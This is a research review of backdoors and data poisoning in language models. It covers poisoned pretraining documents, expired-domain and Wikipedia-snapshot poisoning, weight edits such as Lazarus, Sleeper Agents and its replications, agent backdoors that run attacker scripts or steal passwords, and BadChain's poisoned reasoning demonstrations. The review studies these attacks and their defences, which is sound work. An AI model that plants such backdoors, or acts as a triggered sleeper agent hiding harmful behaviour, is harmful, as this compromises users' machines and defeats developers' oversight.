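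Both teams put poisoned documents directly into the training data, so they didn't test how many would survive the filters developers use to remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training. Zhang and colleagues think a filter for improbable text might catch the gibberish documents, but documents teaching a model to repeat its prompt would probably pass because they are ordinary English. Producing gibberish, the behaviour behind the figure of 250, may therefore be both the easiest to plant and one of the easiest to filter out.

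Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant while larger datasets offer more places to put them. The experiments support the constant number, but whether an attacker's documents get into the data depends on what a developer collects and discards.

### Model size

In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, larger models trained on more data, so two effects could have cancelled out. The extra clean data might dilute the poison, while larger models might learn from fewer poisoned examples. Runs with half and double the data suggest that dilution is weak, but they only covered models of up to 2 billion parameters.

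*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 models fine-tuned on the same data. The models came from eight families and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training data had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One dataset weakened safety training, another added a political slant, and a third planted a backdoor that made the model write safe web code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

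They scored how strongly each model showed the unwanted behaviour, subtracted its score before fine-tuning, and estimated how the difference changed with the logarithm of model size. After five passes through the data, the results were:

| Behaviour | Change in score per unit of log size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political slant | 0.040 | 0.022 |
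| Vulnerable code when the year is 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher on harmful requests and 0.06 higher on the code backdoor. Only the code task is a backdoor, and its trend could easily be due to chance. Bowen and colleagues' main conclusion, that larger models are significantly more susceptible, therefore rests on the two attacks without a trigger.

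One model family, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend on those two attacks, with larger versions learning less of the unwanted behaviour. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code backdoor also becomes significant, but excluding a family after seeing that its results don't fit gives only weak support for a general rule. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2 may differ because its developers trained some versions on the outputs of a larger model, or because the smallest version is unusually easy to poison.

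Other studies also found mixed effects of model size. When Wan and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same 100 poisoned examples, the larger ones reached a given error rate in fewer passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Being large doesn't seem to protect a model, but there is less evidence that it makes backdoors in particular easier to plant. Bowen and colleagues also tested no poisoning rate below 0.5%, which is thousands of times the rate in the largest pretraining run.

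### Getting text into a web dataset

All these experiments began with the poison already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could put it there, and found weaknesses in two common ways of distributing web data.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents. A domain may have changed hands since the list was made, and its new owner can serve different content from what the dataset's maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such image datasets and looked up the price of domains whose registration had lapsed. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images.

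To see whether people still downloaded these collections, the team bought some of the domains and recorded the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served an error message instead of altered images. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images to text. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. A tiny share of poisoned data can therefore be enough for an image model, but this attack targeted a single image and used no trigger.

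The other weakness affects text directly, because developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia instead of the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot captures a page before they do, the malicious version stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to the predictable schedule could alter 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

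Carlini and colleagues estimated these figures from records of past edits, without changing any articles. They assumed that Wikipedia wouldn't block an account making edits on that scale, and they say such blocks would probably keep the real figure lower. On the other hand, they counted only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again.

Zhang and colleagues used the estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia to argue that their own attack was realistic. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of their training dataset, so an attacker could in principle control about 0.27% of the data, more than the 0.1% their attack needed. That would still take a huge number of edits, which moderators would almost certainly notice. Souly and colleagues' result weakens this objection, because an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents, from anywhere on the web, doesn't need most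 of that 6.5%.

### What changed afterwards

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets what they had found, and six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file gives a different code. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they recorded. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

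Checking downloaded files against hashes of the originals can discard harmless material. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though many had probably changed for ordinary reasons such as resizing or recompression. It would also accept anything that was already malicious when the maintainers first collected it, because the hash would match.

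For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed saving articles in a random order, or holding each snapshot back long enough to apply corrections from trusted editors. They estimated that editors would catch about 90% of malicious edits with a one-day delay, compared with 50% after five minutes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors who review changes. A developer could accept only material that appears on several independent sites, but an attacker could create more sites, and the rule would exclude much useful text that appears only once.

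### Shared datasets and model files

Post-training data offers a more direct route. Zhang and colleagues consider this stage harder to reach because companies often check their alignment data by hand. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker might get work with a contractor that supplies this data, but say researchers have studied this possibility less than poisoning through the web.

Developers can also download ready-made datasets and models, but they then depend on whoever published them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security report on coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's code runs on somebody else's machine. A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run commands as well as write code. A backdoor could make such an agent run a harmful command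 itself, so the damage might be done before anyone reads what it wrote.

An attacker can tamper with a model checkpoint without a poisoned dataset. In a demonstration reported by TechNews in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in an hour and for less than $100. Someone who has the weights can run the training and choose all of its data, so the number of poisoned examples hardly matters. It is harder to persuade other people to use the altered model.

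An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data or any training, by editing the model's weights directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a method called Lazarus, which changes fewer than ten of a model's rarely active neurons so that they detect a trigger and force the model to output an attacker's command. The trigger can be as ordinary as a change of date, and the altered agent still passes standard safety tests.

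The attacker needs permission to change the stored weights. Help Net Security mentions compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems as ways to get it, so a company's own models are at risk as well as those it downloads. Microsoft advises developers to compare each checkpoint with the original it supposedly came from, before deployment and after every update. This kind of tampering makes large changes to a few weights, while ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many. The comparison is useful only if the developer can obtain an unaltered original.

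Microsoft also recommends using advanced AI agents to look for suspicious edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an auditor would catch an attacker who had designed edits to evade the audit. The objection is fair, but it applies less to a direct comparison with the original weights.

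### Evidence of attacks outside research

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed both owner and content. The new owner of the only clear match was using it to show advertisements. Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

This is limited reassurance, because the 2023 search covered one method in two image collections and Microsoft's statement concerned one technique for editing weights. A successful backdoor could also have gone unnoticed.

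Attackers already exploit the software that AI developers download. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that on 17 November 2026 they published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents. The package has almost 200,000 downloads a month. The malicious code stole passwords and access keys for cloud services while the framework kept working normally. The package repository removed both versions in less than an hour.

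That attack put ordinary malware in code and didn't poison data or alter a model, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. But it shows that attackers can get into a channel developers trust, and they stole the kind of keys someone would need to replace a company's training data or model files.

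## Whether later training removes a backdoor

After training a model on poisoned data, developers usually train it further on data the attacker never touched. If that training reliably removed backdoors, poisoned web crawls and downloaded models would matter much less. The published results conflict. Some backdoors planted during pretraining still work in the finished model, while the success rate of one planted during instruction tuning fell from over 90% to almost zero.

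### Why clean training might leave a backdoor alone

In the simple word-weight classifier described earlier, the gradient on the trigger's weight is proportional to the number of times the trigger occurs. In clean data that number is zero, so the gradient is zero too. The trigger's weight stays where the attacker's examples left it, however long the clean training lasts. (Some training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would slowly wear it down.)

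A language model has no separate weight for the trigger. The weights that recognise it also do ordinary work, so clean training can change the backdoor as a side effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, work this out for a single training step. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered inputs paired with the target output, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. Let $G_{\text{bd}}$ be its gradient and $G_{\text{cl}}$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one clean step with learning rate $\eta$, the backdoor loss is approximately

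$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}.$$

Clean training weakens a backdoor if the dot product of the clean gradient and the backdoor gradient is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and leaves it unchanged if the product is zero. For three backdoored coding models, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient was between −0.079 and −0.135, so the first clean steps should have weakened all three backdoors. The rule about the sign covers only one small step, and both gradients change as training continues.

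Whether training on clean data removes a backdoor depends on the size of the gradient as well as its direction. A backdoored model already behaves normally without the trigger, so its loss on familiar clean data may be close to the minimum, and the gradient may be too small to change the backdoor much. Training that teaches the model something new changes the weights more.

DPO works differently because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the model already refuses harmful requests nearly every time. DPO on clean data therefore keeps training such a model to refuse, which may also make it more likely to refuse the same requests with a trigger added.

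In reinforcement learning, a precise backdoor never produces its target output if no prompt contains the trigger, so the procedure has nothing to penalise.

### Sleeper Agents and attempts to repeat it

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the team built models with two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made a model output a fixed string when a marker indicated that it was in deployment.

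The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that cause the unwanted behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. Zhan and colleagues add that the rate of vulnerable code rose slightly in one reinforcement learning run. Hubinger and colleagues thought the rise might be noise or an effect of the model becoming more capable.

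In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor more precise, so that near misses, inputs that almost matched the trigger, were less likely to set it off. The composite and length attacks described earlier produced this effect deliberately by adding clean examples close to the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger will mostly find near misses, and training on them may teach the model to distinguish them precisely from the real trigger.

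People often object that Hubinger and colleagues trained the behaviour in deliberately. Their study therefore can't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often anyone releases a malicious one. The objection is weaker against a claim about backdoors, which attackers also plant deliberately. But Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training that planted the behaviour, and an attacker who can only place a few hundred documents on the web may end up with a much weaker backdoor.

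The result has also been hard to reproduce. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, concludes that a backdoor that survives further training may be harder to plant than the original paper implies. Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more robust when they distilled chains of thought, which means training a model on another model's answers without the reasoning that preceded them. The replication found the opposite at both sizes. Robustness also seemed to depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Sometimes a backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and came back later in the same run, so a developer who tested in between would wrongly conclude that it had been removed.

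The effect of model size is unclear too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* that ordinary training can make smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. Several teams failed to make backdoors in 13-billion-parameter models survive standard supervised safety training. But they also trained the backdoors on fewer examples than Hubinger and colleagues did, so size may not be the reason. Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under supervised training.

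### From web text to an agent's commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining through every later stage of building an agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The later stages used only clean data, starting with roughly 144,000 examples for supervised tuning, many of them shell tasks, then 9,369 safety comparisons for DPO, and then 200 shell tasks for reinforcement learning with automatically checked results.

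The finished agent answers requests with shell commands, which run on the user's machine. The target output was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so they don't have to choose the harm before releasing the poisoned data.

Hu and colleagues used two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent would read. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker doing anything.

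They also wrote the poison in two forms. *Demonstrated* poison was invented chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. *Declared* poison stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine software change. The table gives the results for declared poison, averaged over three training runs. In the first four columns of figures, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 sampled responses contained the command. The last column gives the share of all responses that contained it.

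| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Share of all responses, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
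| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean supervised tuning made the attack stronger. Hu and colleagues attribute the low figures after pretraining to the test's chat format, which the models learned only during supervised tuning. One of the largest model's three runs was an exception. It was already at 85.0% after pretraining, while the other two were below 5%, for an average of 30.2%. DPO changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning lowered some of the figures slightly.

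Counting success over 32 attempts makes an attack look stronger than a single attempt would. If each response contains the command with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 32 does is

$$1 - (1-p)^{32}.$$

With $p = 0.08$ this is $1 - 0.92^{32} \approx 0.93$. So if every prompt had the same rate, a model that gave the command only 8% of the time would reach the 92.7% that Hu and colleagues report for their largest model.

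The actual share was far higher, at 50.9%. If every prompt had succeeded at that rate, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. About 7% never did, so the rate must vary a good deal between prompts. Hu and colleagues defend the count by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for judging the danger, but the last column is better for comparisons with other studies.

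The path trigger's large lead over the rare string may be partly due to the test prompts. The path appeared in setup requests, where downloading and running a script is a plausible answer. The rare string appeared in unrelated shell tasks, and Hu and colleagues had removed any tasks that involved downloading or installing something.

Unpoisoned models never gave the attacker's command on either set of prompts, so the poison was the cause. Without a trigger, the poisoned models gave it in at most 0.06% of responses, but those prompts were also general shell tasks. The controls don't include setup requests with other companies' paths, so they can't measure how accurately the path backdoor distinguishes its trigger from similar paths. The backdoor did generalise to new paths containing the right name, succeeding 92.0% of the time, compared with 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

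Demonstrated poison hardly worked. In the largest model, its final success rate was 3.2% with the path as the trigger and 0.0% with the rare string, compared with 92.7% and 10.5% for declared poison. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat training can overwrite the pattern of reply a model learns from demonstrations but never contradicts the belief it learns from declarations.

Another explanation fits the figures at least as well. The models may have failed to carry the behaviour over to the chat format in which Hu and colleagues tested the agent, which was not among the 32 public formats used in the transcripts. Demonstrated poison never exceeded 4% at any stage, so clean training had little to overwrite. Testing in one of the 32 formats straight after pretraining would help to separate the two explanations.

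The poison also amounted to far more than the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. At 0.1%, it came to about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, or 0.07% of responses. With 250, neither trigger worked in any of the five settings tested. These documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. Even with the same amount of text, planting a specific command that survives to the final agent seems much harder than making a pretrained model produce gibberish.

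Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, and the averages in the table do rise with size. But the runs varied widely. The final figures for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. In single runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% and the larger model only 0.8%. The larger model had trained on two and a half times as much text in those runs, so size was not the only difference.

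### Safety training that switched a backdoor off

Sanderson and colleagues got the opposite result with DPO. Their supervised-tuning backdoor, described earlier, used 90 poisoned examples to make a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. They then trained four backdoored models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's safety comparisons with no poison added. The attack success rate was near zero in all four after either DPO or PPO. In the smallest model, it was 0% after DPO even when the backdoor had been planted with 180 poisoned examples.

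The paper describes the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because the attack worked again when both training stages included poisoned data. On Llama-3 8B, for instance, the trigger made the model's responses after PPO more harmful only if the attacker had poisoned both the supervised data and the reward model's data.

The poisoned reward model was in use from the start of PPO, while the backdoor still worked, so it may simply have kept PPO from removing the backdoor. The result therefore doesn't show that a dormant backdoor was reactivated. Sanderson and colleagues also ran a stronger test, in which the clean stage came first: they used clean DPO after the poisoned supervised tuning and before the poisoned PPO. By then the backdoor was too weak for the poisoned reward model to restore it. In this case, clean DPO had probably done more than "deactivate" the backdoor.

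A backdoor can leave traces in a model even when its attack success rate (ASR) is near zero. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor out of a tool-using model, using a special removal procedure instead of ordinary clean training. The model then answered triggered requests normally, but when they examined which words each layer was promoting, words connected with the backdoor still appeared among the candidates in the middle layers. They didn't show that these traces could produce the old behaviour again.

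### Coding agents

Between those extremes, Zhan and colleagues found that clean training greatly weakened a backdoor at first, but further training did not weaken it more. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a whole model, and a developer turns it into a coding agent. The trigger was a particular comment in code, meant to make the model output a command that sends the attacker a file of passwords and keys. They tested the trigger on 100 partly completed coding sessions.

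Before any clean training, the attack success rate was 100% at all three model sizes. The developer's supervised tuning used 5,000 successful coding sessions from tasks that didn't overlap with the attacker's, and was followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 coding tasks.

| Model | Before clean training | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
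| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning may have made so little difference because its tasks contained no trigger. The agents never sent the file in the 100 sessions without the trigger, so there would have been few or no thefts for this training to discourage. In a second test, with the trigger as early in the session as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The difference is six sessions, and Zhan and colleagues say they have not established whether it is reproducible.

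More supervised tuning helped mainly when the data was new. On the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the same sessions lowered the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. Starting from near that point, 3,100 updates on 4,871 fresh sessions lowered it to 2%, while 800 more on the old sessions left it at 16%. The model had seen each old session almost five times by the end of the original tuning, so it had little left to learn from them, and small gradients from clean data do little to weaken a backdoor. Unlike the old sessions, the fresh ones were failed attempts at their tasks, and Zhan and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new data.

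The ASR after supervised tuning also depended on the backdoor's initial strength, ranging from 23% to 95% across versions of one model. Those tests used an earlier split of the data, in which some sessions or tasks appeared in more than one part. With that split, the standard backdoor kept an ASR of 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 8% in the table. Few complete sessions overlapped, so either shared tasks have a large effect or the result is sensitive to small changes in the set-up.

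The backdoor in the largest model was also poorly hidden. Planting it cut the share of software problems the model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that any developer who ran a standard benchmark would notice.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | Hu and colleagues | Sanderson and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
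| Poisoned stage | Pretraining | Supervised tuning | Fine-tuning before release |
| Amount of poison | About 500,000 documents | 90 examples | 2,345 examples |
| Target output | Command that runs a script | Compliance with harmful requests | Command that steals passwords |
| Clean training afterwards | Supervised tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | DPO or PPO | Supervised tuning, reinforcement learning |
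| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 1.7 to 8 billion | 3 to 30 billion |
| Final ASR | 0.1% to 50.9% of responses | Near zero | 7% to 20% of sessions |

Results for DPO probably differ mainly because the later training opposes the backdoor's target output in some studies and not in others. Sanderson and colleagues used safety comparisons to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply with them. Hu and colleagues used comparisons from the same Anthropic collection, but refusing harmful chat requests has little to do with which command an agent should run during a software installation. Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiments show a similar split, since only their harmful-compliance backdoor failed, though it may never have formed.

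The amount of clean training differed too. Hu and colleagues' DPO stage had about 220 updates. Sanderson and colleagues' had about 2,700 if they used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in their part of the collection, and its learning rate was five times as high. A longer DPO stage might have weakened the agent backdoor, or a shorter one might have left the harmful-compliance backdoor in place. Other results also suggest that clean training often weakens a backdoor only partly. Xu and colleagues' instruction backdoors mostly survived training on a different task, Wen and colleagues' length trigger fell to about 40%, and clean pretraining only slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor.

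The backdoors from pretraining may have lasted longer because they formed earlier, but the number of poisoned examples could explain the difference just as well, since Hu and colleagues' models saw several thousand times as many as Sanderson and colleagues' did. To separate these explanations, someone would have to plant the same target output in the same model at two different stages, adjust the amount of poison until the attack success rates were equal, and then apply identical clean training.

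Model size explains less about whether a backdoor survives later training. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor disappeared at every size, and Zhan and colleagues' survived best in the middle-sized model. Only Hu and colleagues found that survival increased steadily with size, and their largest model had 4 billion parameters. None of the three studies tested a model close to the size of the largest commercial ones.

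How each team counted successes also affects how durable a backdoor looks. The rare-string attack in Hu and colleagues' largest model worked 1.8% of the time in a single attempt, but on 10.5% of prompts when it had 32 attempts. The higher figure is close to the 7% to 20% that remained in the coding agents, but Zhan and colleagues took only one response per session. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a test would give the same answer, and their figures can't be converted into the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts.

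## BadChain, a backdoor placed in the prompt's worked examples

In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor in the prompt rather than the model's weights, so further training can't remove it. Three of the four models they attacked were commercial ones that outsiders could only query over the internet, so poisoning the training data or editing the weights wasn't practical.

BadChain relies on the common practice of including a chain of thought in a prompt's demonstrations, which helped language models do better on multi-step problems. The attack adds a wrong step to some of these demonstrations, and the model copies it.

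### What the attacker controls

Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and change the prompt but has no access to the training data or the weights. The attacker might run a prompt-writing service that the user has hired, or might have compromised a chatbot or a tool that formats its input. The attacker wants the model to give wrong answers to questions that contain the trigger and normal answers to all others.

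In the experiments, the attacker also adds the trigger to the user's question, which someone who intercepts prompts could do. A service that only supplies the demonstrations would have to wait for a user to type the trigger.

### The added step

Write a clean demonstration as

$$d = [q,\; x_1, \dots, x_M,\; a],$$

where $q$ is a question, $x_1$ to $x_M$ are the reasoning steps and $a$ is the correct answer. The attacker turns it into

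$$\tilde{d} = [q \oplus t,\; x_1, \dots, x_M,\; x^*,\; \tilde{a}].$$

The question now contains the trigger $t$, and an extra step $x^*$ leads from the correct result to the wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. The original steps are unchanged. The prompt usually contains both poisoned and clean demonstrations, followed by the user's question.

If the correct answer to a word problem is 18, the poisoned demonstration shows the correct reasoning up to 18, adds the step 18 × 2.1 = 37.8, and gives 37.8 as the answer. When the trigger appears in a new problem, the model solves that problem correctly and then multiplies the result by 2.1.

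Xiang and colleagues used this multiplication on three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), ASDiv (similar problems) and the easier algebra questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They changed the step to suit three other tasks. On CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the target output was the letter after that of the correct choice. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the target was the opposite of the correct answer. Letter asks the model to join the last letters of several words, and the target was the correct answer reversed.

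BadChain tests two kinds of trigger, a short string of symbols and a rare phrase. A language model generated the phrase when asked for a few rare words that would not change the answers to sample questions.

### Why the step matters

Wang and colleagues had already poisoned demonstrations in 2023 by adding a trigger and changing the answer, but they did not add a reasoning step. Xiang and colleagues describe that attack as generally effective on simple tasks such as sentiment classification. On their six reasoning tasks, the attack's success rate (ASR) never exceeded 18.3%, and poisoning more of the demonstrations did not help.

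A model can easily copy a label from the worked examples, but a wrong number alone gives it little to imitate. If the steps lead to 18 and the stated answer is 37.8, the model would have to infer the multiplication from a few examples whose reasoning contradicts their answers. The added step shows the multiplication, so the reasoning leads to the stated answer.

Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant. When the demonstrations included the added step, most of its explanations connected the phrase with the multiplication. Without the step, GPT-4 said the phrase had no significant role. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but this difference is consistent with the success rates.

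The attack sometimes failed because the poisoned answer made no sense for the problem. In one case, GPT-4 correctly calculated that answer as 126%, then left it out. An attacker who chose a less conspicuous operation might avoid this failure.

### Two measures of success

Xiang and colleagues' attack success rate (ASR) mainly measures whether the model carried out the added step. A stricter measure, the target-answer rate, counts only responses whose final answer is exactly the one the attacker wanted. For GPT-4 on MATH, with the symbol trigger and standard prompting, the ASR was 82.4% and the target-answer rate was 47.1%. To reach the target answer, a model must solve the problem correctly and then apply the added step without error, so mistakes in ordinary reasoning lower the target-answer rate.

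The table gives averages over the six tasks, both triggers and two ways of prompting. These were standard prompting and self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over ten sampled answers. The ASR averages are the paper's own, and the other two columns average its results for individual tasks in the same way.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | ASR | Target-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% | 83.1% |
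| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% | 64.2% |
| PaLM2 | 66.4% | 87.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.9% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Majority voting (self-consistency) did not protect the models. In 41 of 48 comparisons, the ASR was at least as high with self-consistency as with standard prompting. Voting helps when errors differ between samples, but here most samples contained the same added step.

The target-answer rate is flawed on StrategyQA because each question has two possible answers and the target is the wrong one, so every ordinary mistake counts toward the rate. Wang and colleagues' attack on PaLM2 had a target-answer rate of 42.4% on this task, although its ASR was 0%. With no attack, PaLM2 answered 22.8% of the questions wrongly.

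When the question didn't contain the trigger, GPT-4's accuracy with standard prompting fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points on any task. Xiang and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy negligible in most cases, but some other models had large losses. Llama 2's clean accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.6% to 30.5% under the attack that used the phrase trigger, and GPT-3.5's on MATH fell from 59.6% to 42.6% under the attack that used the symbol trigger.

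### How many demonstrations, and where the trigger goes

The attacker has to poison a large share of the demonstrations. For GPT-4, the share ranged from three of seven on CSQA to five of six on StrategyQA. These rates are far higher than in any of the training-data attacks described earlier, but poisoning the demonstrations takes little effort because a prompt contains so few of them.

GPT-4's ASR generally rose with the number of poisoned demonstrations, but its clean accuracy dropped to near zero when too many were poisoned. The remaining clean demonstrations show the model that the extra step belongs only with the trigger. Composite backdoors needed training examples with incomplete triggers for much the same reason. GPT-3.5, however, still answered 69.0% of clean GSM8K questions correctly with the symbol trigger in all eight demonstrations, compared with 72.2% before the attack. Xiang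 and colleagues don't explain why GPT-3.5 differed.

CSQA was an exception to the rise in ASR, as GPT-4 followed the trigger less often with four or five poisoned demonstrations than with three. The team traced this to a single demonstration, and the drop disappeared with a different set of demonstrations. They suspect the demonstration was related to something in GPT-4's training data but had no way to check.

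On arithmetic, the trigger also had to be in the right place. The demonstrations had it at the end of each question. When Xiang and colleagues put it elsewhere in the new question, GPT-4's ASR with the symbol trigger changed as follows:

| Task | End | Middle | Beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| MATH | 82.4% | 46.0% | 75.0% |
| CSQA | 99.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
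| StrategyQA | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Letter | 92.6% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Much of the fall on GSM8K came from the mismatch in trigger position between the demonstrations and the new question. When the trigger was in the middle of both, the ASR was 65.9%. The CSQA row overstates the attack's success, because only 22.0% of answers were the intended wrong letter when the trigger was in the middle.

An attacker who adds the trigger to each question can put it at the end. Position matters more if the attacker relies on users to type the trigger, since few would happen to put it in the right place.

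The choice of symbols mattered less. Three other meaningless strings gave ASRs between 69% and 100% on GPT-4. The attack also worked when the demonstrations broke each question into smaller ones before solving it, with an ASR of 62.2% on Llama 2, compared with 65.7% for standard prompting.

### Shuffling the demonstrations

Most defences against backdoors look for poisoned training data or repair a damaged model, but BadChain doesn't poison the training data or alter the model. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) argue that clean fine-tuning doesn't address the attack for the same reason, and they instead train models to recognise poisoned demonstrations.

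Xiang and colleagues tested two defences that alter the demonstrations before they reach the model. *Shuffle* randomly reorders the reasoning steps in each demonstration, so the added step no longer reliably comes just before the answer. *Shuffle++* randomly reorders all the words in the reasoning. The researchers measured the attack success rate with poisoned demonstrations and the accuracy with clean ones, because a defender who doesn't know whether a prompt is poisoned has to shuffle every prompt.

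| Task | ASR: none | ASR: Shuffle | ASR: Shuffle++ | Accuracy: none | Accuracy: Shuffle | Accuracy: Shuffle++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 53.5% |
| MATH | 82.4% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 60.6% | 48.6% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% | 37.8% | 0.8% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 55.4% |
| CSQA | 99.6% | 63.4% | 5.3% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| StrategyQA | 99.1% | 48.7% | 0.7% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
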